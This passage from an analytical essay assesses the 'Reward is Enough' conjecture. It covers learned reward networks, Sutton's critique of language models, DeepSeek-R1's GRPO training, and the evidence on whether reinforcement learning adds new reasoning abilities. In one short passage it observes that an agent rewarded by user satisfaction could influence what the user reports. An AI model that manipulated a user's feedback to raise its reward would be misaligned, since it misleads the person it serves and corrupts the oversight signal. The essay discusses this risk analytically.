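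A general assistant needs more than one fixed reward, so the essay proposes a second neural network that turns the agent's interactions with the user and its environment into a single number, which serves as the reward. If the user asks to get fitter, that number might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The agent learns to maximise it, while the user's feedback gradually adjusts the network. If the agent kept pushing for more steps and left the user exhausted, the user's complaints would shift weight from steps to sleep. A small amount of human feedback could therefore guide a large amount of independent learning.

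Silver and Sutton also use this to answer the paperclip maximiser problem, arguing that signs of human concern would change the reward before the machine used up the Earth's resources. They admit that nothing guarantees perfect alignment. They also say that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods, and that agents may be harder to interpret if they move away from human ways of thinking.

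Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, also expects powerful AI to consist of RL agents that have more in common with DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero than with language models. But he "strenuously" disagrees that proponents of this forecast know, even in outline, how to make such agents obey people or care about their welfare. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he predicts that some alignment failures will become a serious problem again because programmers write RL reward functions in code, not in natural language.

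A reward network that learns from the user avoids part of that difficulty, because nobody has to specify the whole goal in advance. But it makes the user's satisfaction the final target, and an agent that deals with someone every day for months has many chances to influence what they report.

### Sutton's case against language models

Sutton has since taken a harder line. In *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), Patel put to him the best argument for starting with text. A pre-trained model gets some answers right from the beginning, so there is something for reward to reinforce. This would solve the problem of a learner that never comes across a reward.

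Sutton rejected the idea that language models provide prior knowledge. He said prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth, so there must be some way to find out whether the guess was right. In his view, a language model learns what a person would say in a given situation but gets no feedback afterwards on whether that was the right thing to say. He also did not accept predicting the next word as a goal, because it "doesn't change the world".

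This objection works against a base model but is weaker against one that also learns from reward. When Patel pointed out that such models had won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton answered that "the math problems are different". He said mathematics is more like computation or planning, where the model does have a goal, finding the proof, whereas the physical world has to be learned from experience. The distinction is reasonable, but in making it Sutton concedes that reward can give a language model a goal wherever something can check the answer.

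Sutton also argues from history. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. He told Patel that starting with human knowledge need not be a mistake in principle, but that in practice it "has always turned out to be bad". He speculated that researchers become too attached to the knowledge they put in. His main example is AlphaZero, which used no human games and surpassed AlphaGo. But Go has exact rules and a program can play it millions of times, so it may be a poor guide to tasks where experience is slow and expensive to gather.

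Sutton objects to learning from a record of what other people did, but he does not insist that all learning come from reward. In the same interview he said that an agent's model of the world is "not learned from reward" but from everything it observes, which is close to what Byrnes had asked for in 2021.

He repeated much of this in 2026. According to The Decoder, he said in a speech that discovery requires producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the best, and that purely generative AI lacks the evaluation. Again, a model trained against a proof checker is not purely generative. His estimate of what language models have achieved may have risen a little. In 2025 he called language "just a small veneer" on intelligence, but in Sequoia Capital's August 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he put language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence.

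### Two companies and two kinds of world

Silver and Sutton have each founded a company to pursue the strict version of the idea. Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence in London. Kahn reports that Silver had long argued that RL was the only way to create AI that could surpass human knowledge. This claim is about what is necessary for superhuman ability, which the 2021 paper's definition of AGI does not require.

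Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, the largest seed investment ever in Europe (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders,' hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*). Junhyuk Oh, one of the company's six new "cofounders," will run its reinforcement learning (RL). In 2025 he was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new RL algorithms. That work may matter because "Reward is Enough" said its theory might need algorithms that nobody had yet found.

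Sequoia Capital, an investor in the company, describes a plan that rules out the broad reading: "No pre-training. No imitation." According to its *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, the learner will acquire everything, from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs, through its own actions "in a world built to teach it". Another investor, in Index Ventures' *The Superlearner*, expects the learner to rediscover language, science and mathematics if it succeeds. These are investors' hopes, but they describe a good test. A machine that developed mathematics without human data would be far better evidence for the agent conjecture than any model trained on textbooks. Its language would not be English, so researchers would have to judge that language by what the machine could do with it.

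In April 2025, Sutton and Silver wrote that existing technology, with the right algorithms, was already "a sufficiently powerful foundation". In July 2026, Sutton announced Oak Lab, based in Toronto, with his former student Khurram Javed. In the announcement, he called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). One weakness he has in mind is catastrophic forgetting, where learning something new damages what a network already knew. An agent meant to learn throughout its life must avoid this, though Sutton thinks the problem can be solved.

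The two founders also differ about where an agent should learn. An artificial world provides experience quickly and with few resources, an advantage AlphaZero had and the robot arms did not. Sutton and Javed hold that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent must keep correcting its approximations. They call this the big world hypothesis. In The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data*, Sutton calls any simulation of the world "microscopic". He also objects that somebody has to decide what artificial data to generate, which brings human judgement back in. The same objection applies to a world built for teaching.

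Each approach has a serious difficulty. Ineffable has to cross the gap between simulation and reality, which Silver says earlier RL agents did not cross. Oak Lab has to learn from experience that arrives only in real time. Only Oak Lab has set a date, with The Next Web reporting that Sutton and Javed aim to build, within five to ten years, a trillion-parameter mind that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

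## What progress in language models shows

### Text and simulated worlds, 2020–2023

From 2020 to 2023, predicting text produced much broader abilities than learning from reward did. GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), learned only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Yet it could translate, answer trivia questions and add two-digit numbers when given a few examples in the prompt.

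OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, after pre-training it to predict text and then post-training it with methods that included reward based on human ratings. OpenAI's technical report compared the model before and after post-training on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the finished one 74.0%, so nearly all of GPT-4's ability on these questions came from learning to predict text.

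Over the same years DeepMind trained agents on reward in simulated worlds, the closest anyone came to testing the agent conjecture. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan et al., 2021) describes XLand, a set of 3D worlds containing coloured cubes, spheres and pyramids. A player gets a reward of 1 at each step while it meets its goal, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. After training on 700,000 games, the agent could earn reward in every test level that a person could solve, including versions of capture the flag, which it had never played. It also learned to experiment until it found something that brought reward.

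Plain reinforcement learning on a fixed mix of tasks did not achieve this. The team needed software that kept changing the tasks to suit the agent's progress, whereas "Reward is Enough" predicted that a single rich environment would pose enough problems by itself.

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, made the worlds harder by hiding some of their rules. For example, two objects might vanish when they touched and leave a third, and the agent had to discover this by experimenting. The team's agent, AdA, used no human data and learned new tasks within minutes, about as fast as trained human players. This is real generality, across a space of more than 10^40 possible tasks. However, AdA had only a little over 500 million parameters, which the team believed was a record for a model trained from scratch by RL, and GPT-3 was more than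 300 times larger. Nothing in XLand could teach an agent to read English or write software. This fits the view in "Reward is Enough" that abilities come from the demands of the environment, but it also shows how much work it takes to build an environment that demands such abilities.

### Reward on top of text

OpenAI made reward central again with o1, a model it announced in September 2024. A chart from the launch, which Lambert reproduces, shows o1's score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rising with the computing power used in training and with the amount used to produce each answer.

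The Chinese company DeepSeek then published a detailed recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The most informative model in the paper is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, because DeepSeek skipped the usual step of first training the base model to imitate worked solutions. DeepSeek trained it using RL with verifiable rewards, meaning a program could check the answers.

For each question the model writes a group of answers, 16 in DeepSeek's case. The program gives each answer i a reward r_i of 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. (DeepSeek also rewarded the model for marking off its reasoning from its answer, which the example below ignores.) The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, then works out how much better or worse each answer did than the rest of its group:

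A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive A_i and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Two limits keep the changes gradual. Once an answer's probability has moved by a set fraction, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the training objective, and a small penalty helps keep the model close to a recent copy of itself. DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions in each.

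Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct answer gets a score of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If only one of the eight is correct, it gets about +2.65, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all eight are correct, or none are, every reward equals the mean and the signal is zero. Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitLens*, note that this makes the choice of training questions central, since the model learns nothing from questions that are far too hard or far too easy.

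R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. When it answered each question 16 times and took the most common answer, it scored 86.7%, well above the average human competitor. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. DeepSeek did not reward these behaviors directly, so they are an example of the effect that "Reward is Enough" describes, in a much richer domain than Go.

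### What pre-training supplies

R1-Zero could improve only because its base model was sometimes right already. If a model answers correctly with probability p, the chance of at least one correct answer in a group of 16 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^16. When p is 10%, about 81% of groups contain a correct answer to learn from. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random in that range would be right one time in a thousand, and only 1.6% of its groups would contain a correct answer. Even then, the algorithm would be reinforcing a lucky guess. A network with no pre-training would produce random tokens, which would hardly ever form an answer in that range.

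The base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a great deal of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages in its training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, and *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the base model may have learned from these. Checking one's work is common in such text, so RL probably did not create this habit in R1-Zero. But DeepSeek also applied RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model that predates o1, so its training data could not have included reasoning from models of that kind. After RL, it scored 22.3% on the same test, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version.

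DeepSeek's early attempts with two other small models, of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful gain, and the company concluded that a base model has to be large enough. Its success with Qwen2-Math-7B suggests that the training text matters too, and an experiment at Harvard supports this. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters from scratch and applied RL to copies saved during training. After only 4 billion tokens of text, a fifth of it mathematics, RL raised the score on grade-school problems from about 2% to about 18%, though some runs at that stage failed to improve. On harder problems, adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text increased the gain from RL much more than making the model four times larger did.

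### New abilities or more reliable ones

A higher score after RL could mean that the model has learned something new, or that it more often finds answers it could already reach. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two by allowing many attempts. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. An invented example with two problems shows how it can reverse a ranking:

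| Model | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its RL-trained version by about nine percentage points when each had 128 attempts per problem. In a separate training run, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. The base models could solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result, because when the researchers read the base model's answers to six AIME problems that it solved only rarely, they found at least one sound solution for five of them.

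On this evidence, reward only selects, as Roitblat said of AlphaZero. But the result has a practical limit, because a model that is right once in 256 attempts doesn't help someone who needs a single answer, unless something can pick out the right one. Yue and colleagues also restrict their conclusion to current methods, and suggest that longer training or interaction with an environment might change it.

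A 2025 project called ProRL trained for longer and reported that the set of solvable problems did grow. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, later tested its successor, ProRL v2, and 19 other released models, and compared each with the model it started from. Yang gave every model eight attempts at each problem and divided the change in score into three parts: finishing before the length limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems the starting model had failed in all eight attempts. The third part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four problem sets. On physics, ProRL v2's whole gain at its training limit came from finishing in time. Of 144 physics problems that only an RL-trained model had solved, only 3.5% still counted as such after Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions.

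These results are strong evidence against the view that training with reward gives models new abilities, but Yang's starting models had already learned to reason at length, several of them by imitating answers from DeepSeek-R1. Any ability that those models picked up from R1 therefore counts as one they already had, even if R1 gained it through reward.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used RL to raise a true base model's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then let the base model write the answers but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, which happened at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35%. So the base model could write almost all of a good solution but chose badly at a few points. Substituting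 the base model's own most likely token at those points helped much less, so the trained model's choices there were better, not just less random.

Other experiments find that RL expands the range of problems a model can solve. When Bansal and colleagues applied RL directly to their base model, it solved more problems both on the first attempt and within 32. The number solved within 32 attempts fell only when they had first trained the model to imitate solutions. But in Yue and colleagues' experiments, the base model often needed more than 32 attempts to overtake the RL-trained one, so the two results may be compatible. *KARL* (2026) reports that, after RL, an agent that searches for information scored higher with its best of two attempts than the base model did with its best of sixteen, though the base model might overtake it with more attempts. The choice of algorithm may also matter. In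 *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a different training objective produced a model that solved three problems that neither the base model nor a GRPO-trained one could.

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) makes the clearest case that RL can give a model new abilities. It compares models taught the component skills of a task separately with models taught the combined task. In the first group, the models trained with RL stayed ahead of those without it through all 512 attempts at the test. In the second group, the models without RL had caught up by 32 attempts. On this account, reward can teach a model to combine skills, but only if the model has already learned them.

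*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that RL builds new chains of reasoning by improving the steps in them. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each right 60% of the time, it completes the task about once in 27,000 attempts, and even 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. At 95% per step, it succeeds more than a third of the time. Making each step more reliable can therefore bring a task within a model's practical reach, which blurs the line between greater reliability and a new skill. For this reason, the finding that reward mostly adds reliability counts less against the agent conjecture than it first appears to, at least for long tasks, though it counts more against the idea that reward could have supplied the steps.

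### How much training now uses reward

Figures for the share of computing power used for RL are incomplete, and the research group Epoch AI calls the data on scaling RL thin. For R1-Zero, the published settings allow an estimate of the most text the model could have generated during RL. It produced 512 answers per step, with a length limit of 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 after that. If every answer had reached the limit, the total would be about 211 billion tokens, or 1.4% of what the base model was trained on. Silver and Sutton expect experience to dwarf human data eventually, but in R1-Zero's training it was far smaller.

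Token counts are only a rough guide to computing power, because much of RL training time goes to generating answers, which uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that RL gets 5–20% of a chip's peak performance and pre-training 15–35%.

The share of computing power used for RL has risen since. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, disclosed using more computing power for RL on its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pre-train the base model. The article takes this as a sign that RL has overtaken pre-training at the leading laboratories, but one company's product is weak evidence for that. The industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) say more cautiously that the laboratories are concentrating on scaling RL, and that it is producing major gains in ability while pre-training continues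 to improve.

RL can use a large share of the computing power in training without contributing an equal share of the model's abilities, because it can teach relatively little per unit. Pre-training gives the model something to learn from at every token, while GRPO gives it one number for an answer that may run to thousands of tokens.

In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes that the best scores on Epoch AI's index of model ability began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, and the writer suggests that Anthropic adopted large-scale RL later. If so, reward has made a large difference to frontier models. But reasoning models also use more computation per answer, so the speedup may not be due to training alone.

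### Two results from 2026

Recent results on ARC-AGI-3 give some reason to doubt the claim that human data limits what a model can do. The test measures whether a system can work out unfamiliar, game-like environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. A model that could only repeat what people had written about familiar problems would be unlikely to score this well.

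In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, as GeekRadar reported. The conjecture held that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, and the model constructed counterexamples. The proof-checking language Lean has verified the main result. The model learned much of what it knows from human text, yet it produced a disproof that no human text contained.

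Neither result refutes the paper's doubt about imitation, because OpenAI presumably trained both models on reward as well as text. The models easily fit the broad reading of "Reward is Enough", but under the strict reading they are not the kind of agent it forecast.

No one can divide the credit between reward and pre-training by looking at the finished models, either. R1-Zero gained 62.3 percentage points on the AIME from reward, but without pre-training the same procedure would have had almost no correct answers to reinforce, so there is no natural way to split the gain. The new results also depend on other factors. Astra's score rose by almost 30 points when only the test setup changed. A proof checker also makes it possible to try many times and keep the one attempt that works, and Yue and colleagues found base models strongest under those conditions.
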